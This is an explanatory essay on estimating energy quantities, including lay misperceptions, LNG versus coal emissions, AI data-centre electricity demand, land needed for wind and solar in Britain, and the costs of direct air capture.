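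Attari (2010), in *Lay perceptions of energy consumption and savings*, reports that participants underestimated the energy used or saved by 15 activities by a factor of 2.8 on average, which is quite good for an order-of-magnitude estimate. But they slightly overestimated the activities that use little energy and greatly underestimated the ones that use a lot, so the options seemed closer in energy use than they are. A decision depends on the ratio between options, and someone who puts a small use 1.5 times too high and a large one 6 times too low will get that ratio wrong by a factor of 9. In the case of freight, participants thought trains, ships and trucks used about the same energy to move a tonne of goods, whereas trucks use roughly ten times as much as either of the others.

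Before these questions, the survey asked participants for the single most effective thing they could do to save energy. The most common answer was turning off the lights (19.6%). Another 5.7% said unplugging appliances, 2.8% named efficient cars and 2.1% insulating the home. Attari classed 55% of answers as cutting back on existing habits and only 12% as switching to more efficient equipment, which experts generally expect to save more. Ignorance may not be the whole explanation. As Attari told State of the Planet in *Survey Shows Many Are Clueless On How To Save Energy* (2010), people may think of what is cheap and easy at the moment, and tenants cannot insulate a roof their landlord owns.

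People who were better with numbers or held stronger pro-environmental attitudes gave more accurate answers, but those who said they did more to save energy gave less accurate ones.

The factor of 2.8 depends partly on the light bulb people were given as a reference point. Lesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Consumers' perceptions of energy use and energy savings*, review 14 studies, including a follow-up that gave people different reference points: a 3-watt LED, the same 100-watt bulb or a 9,000-watt electric furnace. Higher reference points produced higher estimates, and people with no reference point gave the highest. The estimates still spanned too narrow a range, a pattern that several other studies found with different methods. Some of this may be a statistical effect, because when guesses match the truth imperfectly, guesses for extreme values tend to fall closer to the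 middle. Whatever the cause, people who rely on intuition will tend to think options are close when the real differences are large.

### Exported gas against coal

Some comparisons are close, such as the one between coal and exported natural gas. Supporters of US exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid so that ships can carry it, argue that it replaces coal abroad. Burning coal releases almost twice as much CO2 as burning gas for the same heat. But natural gas is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and some of it leaks between the well and the customer. Exported gas warms the climate less than coal only if the leaks are too small to cancel its advantage in CO2.

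Howarth (2024), an ecologist at Cornell University, found that exported American gas has a 33% larger greenhouse gas footprint than coal when warming is measured over 20 years, a result he discussed in an interview with Inside Climate News. Storrow (2024), in *Is LNG dirtier than coal*, sets out the main opposing results, from the US Department of Energy in 2019 and Carnegie Mellon University in 2015. Howarth's estimate also changed considerably between drafts. The Energy Mix reported an early draft that put the footprint of exported gas at up to 2.7 times that of coal, and the Breakthrough Institute's *A Major Paper on Liquified Natural Gas Emissions Is Riddled with Errors* criticized a later draft from May 2024.

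| Estimate | Footprint of exported gas (coal = 1) |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy, gas sent to Asia, over 20 years | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Department of Energy, gas sent to Europe, over 20 years | 0.44 to 1.01 |
| Carnegie Mellon, for generating electricity | 0.68 |
| Carnegie Mellon, for industrial heat, over the short term | 1.04 |
| Howarth, early draft | up to 2.7 |
| Howarth, draft of May 2024 | about 1 to 1.64 |
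| Howarth, final paper | 1.33 |

The threshold is 1, and every figure except the early draft's is within roughly a factor of two of it. If an analyst trusts each study to within a factor of 2, Howarth's 1.33 would make her 75% sure that exported gas is worse than coal. The middle of the Department of Energy's range for Asia, about 0.67, would make her 83% sure that it is better. For her to be 95% sure from Howarth's figure, it would have to be accurate to within 33%.

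Most of the dispute is about how much methane leaks. Gas that yields one megajoule of heat contains about 20 grams of methane. Over 20 years, methane warms the planet about 80 times as much as the same mass of CO2, so each 1% that leaks adds the equivalent of about 16 grams of CO2 per megajoule. The Department of Energy assumed that 0.7% leaks from the American supply chain. According to Clark (2024), a well-regarded study from 2018 put the loss at 2.3%, and Howarth's review found an average of about 2.6%. Going from 0.7% to 2.6% adds about 30 grams. Howarth puts coal at 120 grams in total, so his 33% gap is 40 grams, and the choice of leak rate alone accounts for most of it.

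Better measurements of leaks would therefore help a lot here, but they would not settle the argument, because it also depends on how much the next 20 years matter compared with the next 100, which is a judgement about values. Over 100 years, methane is only about 30 times as powerful as CO2, so the same extra leakage adds 11 grams instead of 30. Howarth holds that gas still equals or exceeds coal over the longer period.

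How the gas is used also matters, because gas power stations usually turn more of their fuel's heat into electricity than coal stations do. If the figures are 50% and 38%, Howarth's 1.33 per unit of heat becomes 1.01 per unit of electricity. Carnegie Mellon's two results differ in the same direction. *Problems with Life Cycle Analyses of U.S. LNG Exports*, a review published by Columbia University, examined a Department of Energy analysis and an influential academic study that reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the methods and data chosen for the department's analysis favour gas and those chosen for the academic study favour coal, without implying that either set was chosen to get a particular answer. Such choices decide the result when the margin is 1.3, though they would hardly matter if it were 30.

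### Whether small quantities add up

Billions of chatbot queries a day might still use a lot of electricity, and MacKay's reply about chargers does not fully answer that worry. His reply works when the threshold grows with the number of people, as a nation's total consumption does, but a local grid's capacity does not grow that way. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but Ritchie (2026), in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts their share at more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. A few grids supply the computing for users worldwide, so a planner in Dublin needs an estimate of total demand.

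For text queries, the total is easy to bound. Spencer and Singh assume 1 Wh per query, deliberately more than the companies report, and 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches:

1 Wh × 10 billion per day × 365 days ≈ 3.6 TWh per year.

The estimate for text queries is less than 1% of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025. Ritchie compares it with the 155 TWh used by data centres that specialise in AI and gets about 2%. Text queries would account for half of that 155 TWh only if the estimate were 21 times too low. If the estimate is good to within a factor of 10, the chance that it is this far too low is under 2%.

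So ordinary chatbot questions are almost certainly a minor part of AI's electricity use. Ritchie calls the rest the "missing" energy. Training does not seem to explain it, since even some of the largest models reportedly took less than 1 TWh to train. She thinks the most likely explanation is AI that people use without asking it anything, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation, but the companies publish no breakdown. The 155 TWh estimate is better supported because the IEA derives it from server shipments and the power the servers draw, not from query counts.

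Other tasks use far more energy than a text query. Spencer and Singh compare tasks by counting only the electricity the chips use. A medium-sized model uses about 0.05 Wh for a short text answer. The same model uses about 50 Wh, or 1,000 times as much, when it works as an agent, planning a job and carrying it out over four to six rounds with a long chain of reasoning in each. Video can also take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as text. Ritchie quotes, with some scepticism, an estimate of nearly 1 kWh for a five-second clip, about as much as 3,000 text queries.

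These tasks can reverse the advice to individuals. Ritchie imagines someone who gives an agent four jobs an hour for six hours a day. She doubles the 50 Wh per job to allow for cooling and the rest of the building, which makes 2.4 kWh a day. That is about 7% of the average American's electricity, or seven times a 1% threshold. The person who asks ten questions a day might also say that they "use AI every day", but they use 3 Wh, which is far below the threshold.

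Agents also remove a natural limit on demand for chatbots, which is how much people can read. The IEA calculates, in slides on its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than the world's adults could read in a year. Agents can keep running without anyone reading their output. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, includes a rough estimate of what this could mean for electricity use. If a billion people each had ten agents, and each agent made 1,000 requests a day at 0.2 Wh, the total would be 2 TWh a day, or 2.5% of the world's electricity. Over a year, that is 50% more than all data centres used in 2025. Each request would still use a trivial amount of electricity, but each person's agents would make 10,000 requests a day and use 2 kWh, more than 150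 times as much as an idle phone charger.

The total therefore depends on the number and mix of tasks at least as much as on the energy per task. Spencer and Singh report that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while the electricity used by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If the tenfold fall applied to everything those data centres do, their workload must have grown about fifteenfold. The IEA expects electricity use by all data centres to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of global electricity, and use by AI-focused ones to triple. Even a precise figure for the energy of a text query would not let a planner check that forecast, because the companies have not disclosed how much of their planned capacity is for text, video, agents or training.

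## Using physical limits to judge how much land renewable energy needs

When an estimator has no good best guess for an input but knows a value it can't exceed, they can calculate with that limit instead. This is called bounding, and it can be used to test a proposal to run Britain on crops grown for fuel. Nobody knows what those crops would yield on mountains or in cities, but MacKay puts the yield of energy crops in Europe at about half a watt per square metre. Britain had about 4,000 m² of land per person in 2008. If all of it yielded that much, it would supply each person with 2,000 W, or 48 kWh a day, but the average person used 125 kWh a day. The proposal fails even on this generous assumption, so a more accurate estimate of the yield isn't needed.

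A generous limit can show that a source is too small, but it can't show that the source is large enough. If the crops had come to 200 kWh a day, the true figure might still have been 20. A pessimistic limit is needed to show that a source is large enough. Britain now uses about 10 kWh of electricity a day per person, or 420 W on average. MacKay estimates that solar farms produce 5 W per square metre. Even at half that output, they would need only 170 m² per person, or less than 5% of the land. Britain therefore has enough land for solar farms to generate that much electricity over a year, although they would generate most of it in summer and none at night.

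When calculating a bound rather than a central estimate, estimators deliberately err on the generous side for every input. This makes the limit safer, provided that each value really is generous.

MacKay gets this point wrong in an aside about the Middle Ages. The average European then used about 20 kWh a day, mostly from wood, and needed 10,000 m² of forest to supply it. Since Britain has only 4,000 m² per person, he concludes that it could no longer live sustainably even with a medieval lifestyle and forest covering the whole country. That is true of forest, but land can yield much more energy in other uses. On these figures, forest yields about 0.08 W per square metre, a sixth of what he allows for energy crops, which could supply the same 20 kWh a day from 1,700 m².

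### MacKay's account for Britain

MacKay converts demand of 125 kWh a day per person into a constant 5,200 W, then divides it by Britain's 4,000 m² of land per person to get 1.3 W per square metre. He divides this by each renewable source's power density, which is the average power it delivers per square metre of land or sea, to find the share of the country that the source would have to cover to meet demand.

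The share of land that renewable energy would need varies a lot between countries. In a 2010 article for Caltech's magazine, MacKay puts energy demand at 0.3 W per square metre in the United States and 0.1 W per square metre worldwide. The United States could just about meet its demand by covering the whole country with energy crops, but Britain could not.

His figure for wind comes from a short calculation. Air weighs about 1.3 kg per cubic metre, and he takes 6 metres per second as a typical wind speed. The power passing through each square metre of an upright hoop is then

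½ × 1.3 × 6³ ≈ 140 W.

No turbine can capture all of this, because the air needs some speed left to get out of the way. The German physicist Albert Betz showed in 1919 that the most a turbine can take is 59%, and MacKay assumes 50%. A turbine with blades sweeping a circle of diameter d covers an upright area of 0.785d². Turbines lose significant power if they stand closer together than five diameters, so each one needs a square of land 5d across, or 25d². The power per square metre of land is therefore

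140 × 50% × 0.785d² ÷ 25d² ≈ 2.2 W.

The diameter cancels, so bigger turbines don't help much, except by reaching the faster wind higher up. Wind speed matters far more, because the power depends on its cube. Bedford's average wind speed is about 4 metres per second, which would reduce the answer to 0.65 W. MacKay also leaves out gusts, which partly offsets this overestimate because gusty wind carries more energy than steady wind of the same average speed.

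He checks the result against Whitelee, a wind farm then under construction near Glasgow, with 322 MW of capacity on 55 km². Turbines produce less than their maximum most of the time, and the ratio of average to maximum output is the capacity factor. If Whitelee's is 33%, the farm delivers an average of 2 W per square metre.

At 2 W per square metre, turbines across the whole of Britain would supply about 200 kWh a day per person, more than the 125 kWh per person that the country used. So this limit does not rule out wind. MacKay gets his "maximum plausible" figure of 20 kWh by guessing that people could really imagine covering "Maybe 10%?" of the country. That is a judgement about politics and landscape, and a reader who would accept 30% gets 60 kWh.

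The table shows how much of Britain each source would have to cover to meet the 2008 demand, and a smaller demand of 50 kWh of electricity a day from MacKay's plans for 2050. The last figure for crops assumes that power stations turn 40% of the crops' energy into electricity.

| Source | Power density (W/m²) | Share of Britain for 125 kWh a day | Share of Britain for 50 kWh of electricity a day |
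|---|---|---|---|
| Energy crops | 0.5 | 260% | 260% |
| Onshore wind | 2 | 65% | 26% |
| Solar farms | 5 | 26% | 10% |

MacKay concludes that renewable energy facilities have to be "country-sized" to make a real difference. He doubts that the British would accept this, and guesses that after a public consultation they would get about 18 kWh a day from all renewables. *Sustainability made simple*, a 2009 review in Physics World, considers some of his estimates accurate only to within a factor of about two and expresses concern that policymakers would treat them as final. An error of that size would not make energy crops practical, but it could reduce the area needed for solar farms from a quarter of the country to an eighth.

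Energy sources also differ in how much they limit other uses of the land they cover. A farmer can graze sheep or grow wheat between wind turbines, but has much less use for the ground under solar panels.

### What has held up since 2008

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that the 125 kWh is primary energy, which counts the energy in fuel before it is burned. Much of that energy is wasted. In MacKay's simplified Britain, power stations took in 45 kWh of fuel per person to deliver 18 kWh of electricity. A petrol car uses about 80 kWh per 100 km, and an electric one about 20. Wind turbines and solar panels produce electricity directly, so they don't have to replace the wasted energy.

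MacKay deals with this in the second half of the book. In his plans for 2050, most transport runs on electricity (18 kWh a day), heat pumps warm most buildings (12 kWh), and everything else uses 18 kWh. He rounds the 48 kWh total up to 50 to allow for grid losses. But the famous conclusion about country-sized plant comes in the first half, where he compares demand of 125 kWh a day, mostly fuel, with renewable energy that is mostly electricity. Electrifying the economy cuts the land needed for wind or solar power by a factor of about 2.5. His plans leave out industry, farming and imported goods, so a full account would add back some of the demand.

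Britain's primary energy use has since fallen to roughly 80 kWh a day per person, but the population has grown to about 69 million, which leaves 3,500 m² each. Demand is therefore just under 1 W per square metre, down from 1.3 in 2008. Existing uses of electricity have fallen from 18 kWh a day per person to about 10, so MacKay's electrified Britain would now need about 40 kWh. Spread over the smaller area per person, that is 0.5 W per square metre, the same as in his plans.

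Hornsea 3, a new wind farm in the North Sea, will have nearly 3,000 MW of turbines spread over about 700 km². Simão Ferreira, Larsen and Sørensen (2025), in *A theoretical upper limit for offshore wind energy extraction*, calculate that the farm can average 2.0 W per square metre, compared with the 3 W that MacKay allowed for offshore wind. At 2.0 W per square metre, Hornsea 3 would supply about half a kilowatt-hour a day for each person in Britain. To supply 40 kWh a day each, the country would need about 85 wind farms of this size, covering 60,000 km² of sea, an area equal to about a quarter of Britain's land.

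Fuel crops look like the weakest part of MacKay's plans on his own numbers, because they use so much land for so little energy. Each of his first five plans gives a quarter of Britain to crops and managed woodland, which supply 7 kWh a day per person. At his figure of 2 W per square metre, wind farms on the same land would supply 48 kWh, as much as the entire demand for electricity. He included the crops to provide liquid fuel for the few vehicles that can't easily run on electricity.

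His cost estimates have held up much less well than his area estimates. A sixth plan, priced at 2008 costs, included solar farms at £190 billion for an average output of 5 GW, or £38 per average watt. Offshore wind came to about £4 and nuclear power to £1.50. When he guessed what a free market with a high carbon price would build, he therefore left out solar and offshore wind and got 44 of the 50 kWh from nuclear power.

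MacKay said the cost of solar might fall dramatically, and it has. A British solar farm now costs well under £1 per watt of capacity, compared with about £4 in his plan. The cost of offshore wind rose for several years after 2008, fell steeply in the late 2010s and has since risen again. The book's estimates of land area are still usable but its prices are not, because the areas depend mostly on sunlight, wind and population, which change slowly, whereas costs can fall by a large factor within a decade or so.

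### Turbines that slow each other's wind

Multiplying MacKay's 2 W per square metre by the area of a country also assumes that the wind is as strong at the last turbine as at the first, a problem that a better figure for wind speed could not fix. The five-diameter spacing allows for the effect of a turbine's near neighbours, but not for the effect of thousands of turbines upwind.

In a small wind farm, fresh wind arrives from the side. Doubling the farm's length and width quadruples the number of turbines but only doubles the wind blowing in across its edge. Deep inside a very large farm, most of the energy has to come down from faster air above, and the atmosphere supplies it slowly. Averaged over the globe, winds lose only about 1.9 W per square metre to friction of all kinds. Whitelee, at 55 km², was too small for this limit to be noticeable.

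Adams and Keith (2013), in *Are global wind power resource estimates overstated?*, tested how much wind farms reduce their own output by slowing the wind. They added turbines to a regional weather model as a drag on the lowest layers of air, which turned part of the wind's energy into electricity and part into turbulence. They placed imaginary wind farms of 2,700, 30,000 and 270,000 km² on the plains of the central United States, varied the capacity per unit area, and ran the model through ten days of January 2006. They compared the output with what the same turbines would have produced in undisturbed wind.

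Two of the runs had similar total capacity. One had 120 GW on 30,000 km², and its capacity factor fell from 21.9% in undisturbed wind to 12.1%. The other spread 135 GW over nine times the area, and its capacity factor fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. The second farm therefore produced about 35 GW on average, while the first produced less than 15 GW with nearly the same number of turbines.

In all the runs, output levelled off at around 1 W per square metre. Beyond a certain density, extra turbines slowed the wind so much that they added nothing. Adams and Keith conclude that farms larger than about 100 km² are unlikely to produce much more than this. Keith said in *Rethinking wind power* (Harvard SEAS, 2013) that "people have often thought there's no upper bound for wind power".

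Most earlier estimates of the world's wind resource added up local ones. In 2005, Cristina Archer and Mark Jacobson calculated that turbines could produce 72 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) from the windiest 12.7% of the world's land, assuming 4.3 W per square metre. Adams and Keith think this is about four times too high. Jacobson and Archer later used a global model that accounted for turbines slowing the wind. They again got 72 TW, but from all the land outside Antarctica, or only about 0.5 W per square metre.

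Adams and Keith's simulation covered only ten days and used evenly spaced turbines, whereas developers choose the windiest spots. But simulations of a month of summer weather over three larger regions showed the same pattern, as did two global models. Antonini and Caldeira (2021), in *Spatial constraints in large-scale expansion of wind power plants*, also put the limit for large farms at around 1 W per square metre, although small ones can exceed 10. They add that the slower air behind a large farm can extend for tens of kilometres, reducing the wind that reaches neighbouring farms.

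The limit varies by location. In a second paper, *Atmospheric pressure gradients and Coriolis forces provide geophysical limits to power density* (2021), Antonini and Caldeira relate it to latitude and to the air pressure differences that drive the wind. Adams and Keith also warn against relying too heavily on the exact number, since windier regions should have a higher limit.

The North Sea appears to be one of those regions. Simão Ferreira and colleagues tested a simple formula for output against 72 offshore wind farms with a combined 420 years of operation. The real farms averaged 89% of the predicted output, about as expected after breakdowns and maintenance. For planned European farms, the formula gives between 2.0 and 4.5 W per square metre, even though some of them cover more than 1,000 km². That is well above 1 W per square metre, but most of these farms do not exist yet, and the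 formula does not account for neighbouring farms.

### What existing wind farms produce

Miller and Keith (2018), in *Observation-Based Solar and Wind Power Capacity Factors and Power Densities*, looked at real American wind farms instead of a model. A wind farm's power density is its electricity output divided by its area, so they had to decide where each farm ends. To estimate a farm's area, they assigned each turbine the ground closer to it than to any other turbine, then multiplied the median area per turbine by the number of turbines.

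A study first reported that wind farms generated an average of 0.50 W per square metre in 2016. This figure was too low because the study used an incorrectly specified map projection to measure the farms' areas. A 2019 correction raised the average for 430 wind farms to 0.90. The figure for solar farms changed only from 5.4 to 5.7, so solar's advantage over wind fell from about tenfold to about sixfold.

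The correction nearly doubled the main result, but Miller and Keith kept their conclusions. The best tenth of farms reached about 1.5 W per square metre, and farms above roughly 100 km² produced only about 0.5.

These observations are weaker evidence for a physical limit than they look. If the turbines were depleting each other's wind, their capacity factors should be low, as in the crowded simulation, but the American farms averaged 35%. Their power density was low mainly because developers had installed only about 2.7 MW per square kilometre, on land that is often cheap and plentiful. Capacity factors rose over the years while developers spaced turbines further apart, and the power density hardly changed. So 0.90 is a good guide to how much land American wind farms take up, but planners can't use it to predict what would happen if turbines were packed more tightly.

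Enevoldsen and Jacobson (2021), in *Data investigation of installed and output power densities of onshore and offshore*, measured 16 onshore and 7 offshore wind farms around the world. Their average for onshore farms in Europe was 6.64 W per square metre, seven times Miller and Keith's figure. Their offshore average was 2.94 W per square metre. They argue that previous studies wrongly counted empty space outside the farms and between clusters of turbines.

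The turbines performed much the same in both studies, with average capacity factors of 33.5% and 35%. Nearly all of the sevenfold gap comes from the area that each team divided by, as Enevoldsen and Jacobson note. Both definitions are reasonable for some purposes. A landowner with one cluster of turbines may want the smaller area, but multiplying 6.64 W/m² by the area of a country would be a mistake, because the smaller area leaves out the gaps where the wind recovers.

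### Which conclusions survive

For Britain, the lower limit strengthens MacKay's argument. At 1 W per square metre, turbines covering the whole country would supply about 96 kWh a day per person at the 2008 population, less than the 125 kWh each person then used. With MacKay's original figure, covering the whole country would have met consumption, so his argument depended on his guess that turbines could cover only 10% of the land. At the lower limit, wind on that 10% would supply 10 kWh a day per person instead of 20.

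The limit is less of a problem for his 2050 plans than for his calculation for the whole country. The plan that he priced has 52 onshore wind farms of 100 km² each, about the size at which Adams and Keith find that the limit begins to matter. If builders scatter them widely, the farms may still produce 2 W per square metre. The limit matters more for his most wind-heavy plan, which needs an average of 80 GW from wind. That would take 40,000 km² at 2 W per square metre, or 80,000 km² at 1 W, which is a third of Britain's land area, though much of it could be at sea. The figures for solar farms don't change, because a panel doesn't reduce the sunlight reaching the next field.

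Some national plans depend on the old assumption. The Dutch government planned offshore wind farms with 10 MW per square kilometre and a capacity factor of 51.5%. Simão Ferreira and colleagues calculate that it should expect at most 34.6%, so the official figure is nearly 50% too high. A later version of the plan places the turbines slightly closer together and assumes an even higher average output from each one. That version relies on offshore wind for about 60% of the country's carbon-free electricity in 2040, so more than a fifth of the carbon-free supply would be missing. Each unit of electricity would also cost more, because the same turbines would produce less. If electricity cost €80 per megawatt-hour at a capacity factor of 50%, it would cost about €116 at 34.6%. For Hornsea 3, by contrast, the published capacity factor of 47% is close to the 46% the formula gives.

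These limits most affect claims about whole continents. Power Systems Design reported on a study that found room in Europe for more than 11 million extra turbines on almost 5 million km², an area about twenty times the size of Britain. The turbines would generate 497 exajoules a year (an exajoule is about 280 TWh), compared with an expected world energy demand of 430 exajoules in 2050. That requires about 3 W per square metre. At 1 W per square metre, the same land would supply 158 exajoules a year, a little over a third of the demand.

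Archer and Jacobson's original estimate of 72 TW of wind power was nearly five times the world's total energy use, which MacKay puts at an average of 0.1 W per square metre of land. At 1 W per square metre, the same windy land would produce about 17 TW, which is only slightly more than total energy use but still more than four times the world's present electricity use.

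## Estimating the cost of removing carbon dioxide from the air

Physical limits also apply to direct air capture, which removes CO2 from ordinary air with chemical equipment. Fans blow air past a material that binds the gas. Heat or a vacuum then releases the gas, so the operator can store it underground and reuse the material. The concentration of CO2 in the air determines the minimum energy this takes. There is little dispute about that minimum, but three well-known estimates of the cost, published between 2011 and 2018, range from $94 to $1,000 a tonne.

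### The minimum energy

CO2 makes up about 420 parts per million of air, so it contributes 0.00042 atmospheres to the air's pressure. Separating it takes at least as much work as compressing it from that pressure to one atmosphere. For one mole of gas (44 grams, in the case of CO2) at a constant temperature T, that work is

RT × ln(final pressure ÷ starting pressure),

where R is the gas constant, 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this gives

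8.31 × 300 × ln(1 ÷ 0.00042) ≈ 19,400 joules,

or about 19 kilojoules per mole. A tonne contains about 22,700 moles, so the minimum is 440 million joules, or roughly 120 kWh per tonne.

*Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a 2025 review for the American Physical Society (APS) by Taylor, Marston and colleagues in PRX Energy, gives the same figure. *Getting real about capturing carbon from the air*, by Herzog, Morris and colleagues, uses 133 kWh. A slightly higher number makes sense for a plant that captures most of the CO2 passing through it, because the remaining CO2 becomes more dilute and harder to extract.

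Because the minimum energy depends on the logarithm of the CO2 concentration, dilution raises it relatively little. The exhaust of a coal-fired power station is roughly 300 times as rich in CO2 as air, but the minimum energy to capture a tonne from it is still about a third of that for air. Dilution has a much larger effect on the size of the equipment. A cubic metre of air contains about three-quarters of a gram of CO2, so even a plant that captured all of it would have to process 1.3 million cubic metres per tonne. Herzog and colleagues put the usual figure at 1.8 million. One design for capturing a million tonnes a year needs an air intake about three storeys high and three miles long.

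Real plants also use far more than the minimum energy. Taylor and colleagues expect most designs to need at least three to ten times as much. Herzog and colleagues say the best current processes need about eight times the minimum, or 1,200 kWh per tonne including compression for storage. That is an efficiency of 10%, and a worse plant might be only 5% efficient. The percentages in the table are shares of the world's current electricity use, about 32,000 TWh a year.

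| Energy per tonne | Removing 10 Gt a year | Removing 40 Gt a year |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kWh (the minimum) | 1,200 TWh (4%) | 4,800 TWh (15%) |
| 1,200 kWh (10% efficiency) | 12,000 TWh (38%) | 48,000 TWh (150%) |
| 2,400 kWh (5% efficiency) | 24,000 TWh (75%) | 96,000 TWh (300%) |

### What the energy requirement settles

A perfect machine could remove all the world's emissions using 15% of the world's electricity, so the theoretical minimum alone rules out very little. At realistic efficiencies, removing them would take 1.5 to 3 times the electricity the world uses. Direct air capture therefore can't replace cuts in emissions unless the power supply grows enormously. Removing even 10 Gt a year at 10% efficiency would need about 270,000 km² of solar farms at MacKay's 5 W per square metre, an area somewhat larger than Britain.

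Taylor and colleagues calculate that a smaller programme, removing 1 Gt of carbon dioxide a year, would take 40 to 140 GW of continuous power, or 1 to 4% of the world's electricity generation in 2021.

The power also has to be clean. If generating it emits a fraction x of the CO2 that the plant captures, each tonne of net removal takes 1/(1 − x) times as much energy. Taylor and colleagues calculate this for a coal-fired station that emits a kilogram of CO2 for every 0.9 kWh. Powering a capture plant that uses three times the minimum energy, plus compression, would emit about half as much CO2 as the plant captured, which doubles the energy per net tonne. At five times the minimum, the energy per net tonne roughly quadruples. At eight times, the power station emits more than the plant captures. Herzog and colleagues put the emissions at 1.2 tonnes for every tonne captured.

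Using 1,200 kWh of clean electricity to replace coal power would therefore prevent about 1.2 tonnes of emissions, slightly more than the one tonne the same electricity could remove from the air. A capture plant that used half as much energy would reverse that advantage. But replacing coal power doesn't require building a capture plant, which strengthens the case for doing it first.

### Three estimates of the cost

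At 10 cents per kWh, 1,200 kWh costs $120. At 2 cents, which some studies assume for renewable power, it costs $24. The rest of the cost is equipment, finance, labour and storage, and thermodynamics is much less useful for estimating those.

In 2011 an APS panel estimated a cost of roughly $600 per tonne of CO2 for one design, in which a liquid absorbs the gas as it flows over steel packing in towers. The same year, House and colleagues estimated $1,000 using a more general argument. They started from the energy that separation requires and from evidence that industrial plants fall further short of ideal efficiency when the gas they separate is more dilute. CO2 in air is very dilute, so they expected air capture to be inefficient and expensive.

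Carbon Engineering, a Canadian company, published a much lower range in 2018, $94 to $232 per tonne. It had built a pilot plant in British Columbia that captured hundreds of tonnes of CO2 a year. It then estimated the cost of the components for a plant that could capture a million tonnes a year, which it expected to run at about 90% of capacity. The range covers different configurations and interest rates.

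Nielsen compares the three estimates in his notes. The APS's estimate differs from Carbon Engineering's mostly because the designs differ. When Carbon Engineering costed the APS's design, it got roughly the same cost as the APS. But the APS had chosen packing that cost $1,700 per cubic metre, while Carbon Engineering used plastic packing that cost less than $250. The APS's towers also cost about four times as much per square metre of air intake, and air met twice as much resistance in them. So $600 may have been a good estimate for the APS's design, but more accurate steel prices would not have revealed that a cheaper design was possible.

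House and colleagues' estimate differs from Carbon Engineering's partly because they used different methods. House and colleagues argued from industrial experience, which includes the inefficiencies of existing plants but doesn't account for improvements in design. Carbon Engineering added up the costs of components, which can account for a better design but leaves out problems that nobody has met yet. The company answered its critics by pointing out that it had built a working plant. That pilot is good evidence that the chemistry works, but weak evidence about the cost of a plant thousands of times larger. The energy source also matters. Electricity prices appear to drive House and colleagues' result, whereas Carbon Engineering planned to get its high-temperature heat from natural gas, which is usually cheaper.

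Carbon Engineering also had a reason to favor a low figure, since it needed investors and raised $68 million from them in 2019. Nielsen acknowledges this but was inclined to trust the lead author, David Keith, who had written candidly about his own uncertainties in a book on another subject. Keith co-founded the company, and he is also the physicist whose simulations lowered other people's estimates of wind power. Herzog co-wrote House's 2011 paper, so his later criticism of low estimates is not independent of the $1,000 figure.

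Some of the disagreement may be about what to count. Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues (2026) find in *Costs and Potentials* that some published costs of carbon removal include capital and others only running costs, that some describe a first plant and others a mature industry, and that it is often impossible to tell which.

### Why a factor of ten matters here

Nielsen instead started with different prices and worked out what each would mean for the United States, which emitted about 6 Gt of CO2 a year. The last row of the table extends his calculation to House and colleagues' estimate.

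| Cost per tonne | Cost of capturing 6 Gt a year | Something of about that size | Cost per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $60 billion | Complying with the Clean Air Act in 2010 ($65.5 billion) | $200 |
| $100 | $600 billion | The US military budget in 2019 ($700 billion) | $2,000 |
| $200 | $1.2 trillion | All US spending on energy in 2017 ($1.1 trillion) | $4,000 |
| $1,000 | $6 trillion | More than a quarter of the US economy in 2019 | $20,000 |

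A tenfold error would not change the comparison between a phone charger and a car, but here it could mean an expense the size of the military budget instead of one typical of a familiar, if contentious, kind of regulation. If an analyst's best estimate is $100 and is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the true cost could be in the first row of the table or the last.

The three estimates settle one of Nielsen's comparisons, the one with $10 per tonne. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about $300. With an error factor of 10, the margin rule gives a 99% chance that the cost is above $10, but about a one in five chance that it is below $100. The energy required is a separate reason to doubt the $10 figure. At 1,200 kWh per tonne, electricity would have to cost about 0.8 cents per kWh, and everything else would have to be free. Even if engineers cut the energy use to three times the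 minimum, plus compression, the equipment would have to be free and electricity would have to cost less than 2.3 cents per kWh.

Nielsen thought the effective cost might still fall tenfold, partly through better technology and partly because Americans could emit less. People in France and Sweden emit about 5 tonnes each a year, a quarter of the American figure, so capturing all of it at $100 a tonne would cost them $500 a year. But emitting less reduces the number of tonnes to capture, not the price of each, so this part of his argument supports cutting emissions first.

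He also treated direct air capture as a worst case. If it works at a tolerable price, solving the problem can't cost more than that, and some other method will probably cost less. The logic is sound, but an upper limit needs pessimistic inputs, and he used Carbon Engineering's numbers "for the sake of argument". He knew they might be too low, remarking that there is "nothing quite as inexpensive as an industrial plant that exists only on paper". With House and colleagues' $1,000, the upper limit would be $6 trillion a year, which is too high to be reassuring.

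### What operating plants have achieved

The largest working plant is Mammoth, which the Swiss company Climeworks opened in Iceland in May 2024. It runs on heat and electricity from a geothermal power station. Climeworks planned 72 containers of capture equipment but stopped at 12 when these captured less than expected. *Climeworks Mammoth* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that the plant removed a net 119 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first half of 2025 and 675 tonnes in the first half of 2026.

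The second figure comes to about 1,350 tonnes a year. Climeworks expects the complete plant of 72 containers to remove 20,000 to 22,000 tonnes a year, so the 12 containers should remove about 3,500. They now achieve roughly 40% of that, up from 7% a year earlier. Climeworks has upgraded two of them, and each now captures its intended 1.37 tonnes a day. At that rate, the complete plant would capture 36,000 tonnes a year, its advertised capacity. But after stoppages, maintenance and the plant's own emissions, the upgraded containers deliver only 40 to 50% of this theoretical maximum. At 40 to 50%, the complete plant would remove 14,000 to 18,000 tonnes a year, less than Climeworks expects.

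An independent audit, *Climeworks Mammoth Facility Output Audit Report* (Hardwick and Chatterton, 2026), verified that the Mammoth plant stored 124 tonnes of carbon dioxide in September and October 2025, and that running it caused 42 tonnes of emissions. The net removal was therefore 82 tonnes, so each net tonne cost about one and a half times as much as each stored tonne. The net figure excludes emissions from building the plant, which Climeworks will start to deduct in 2029.

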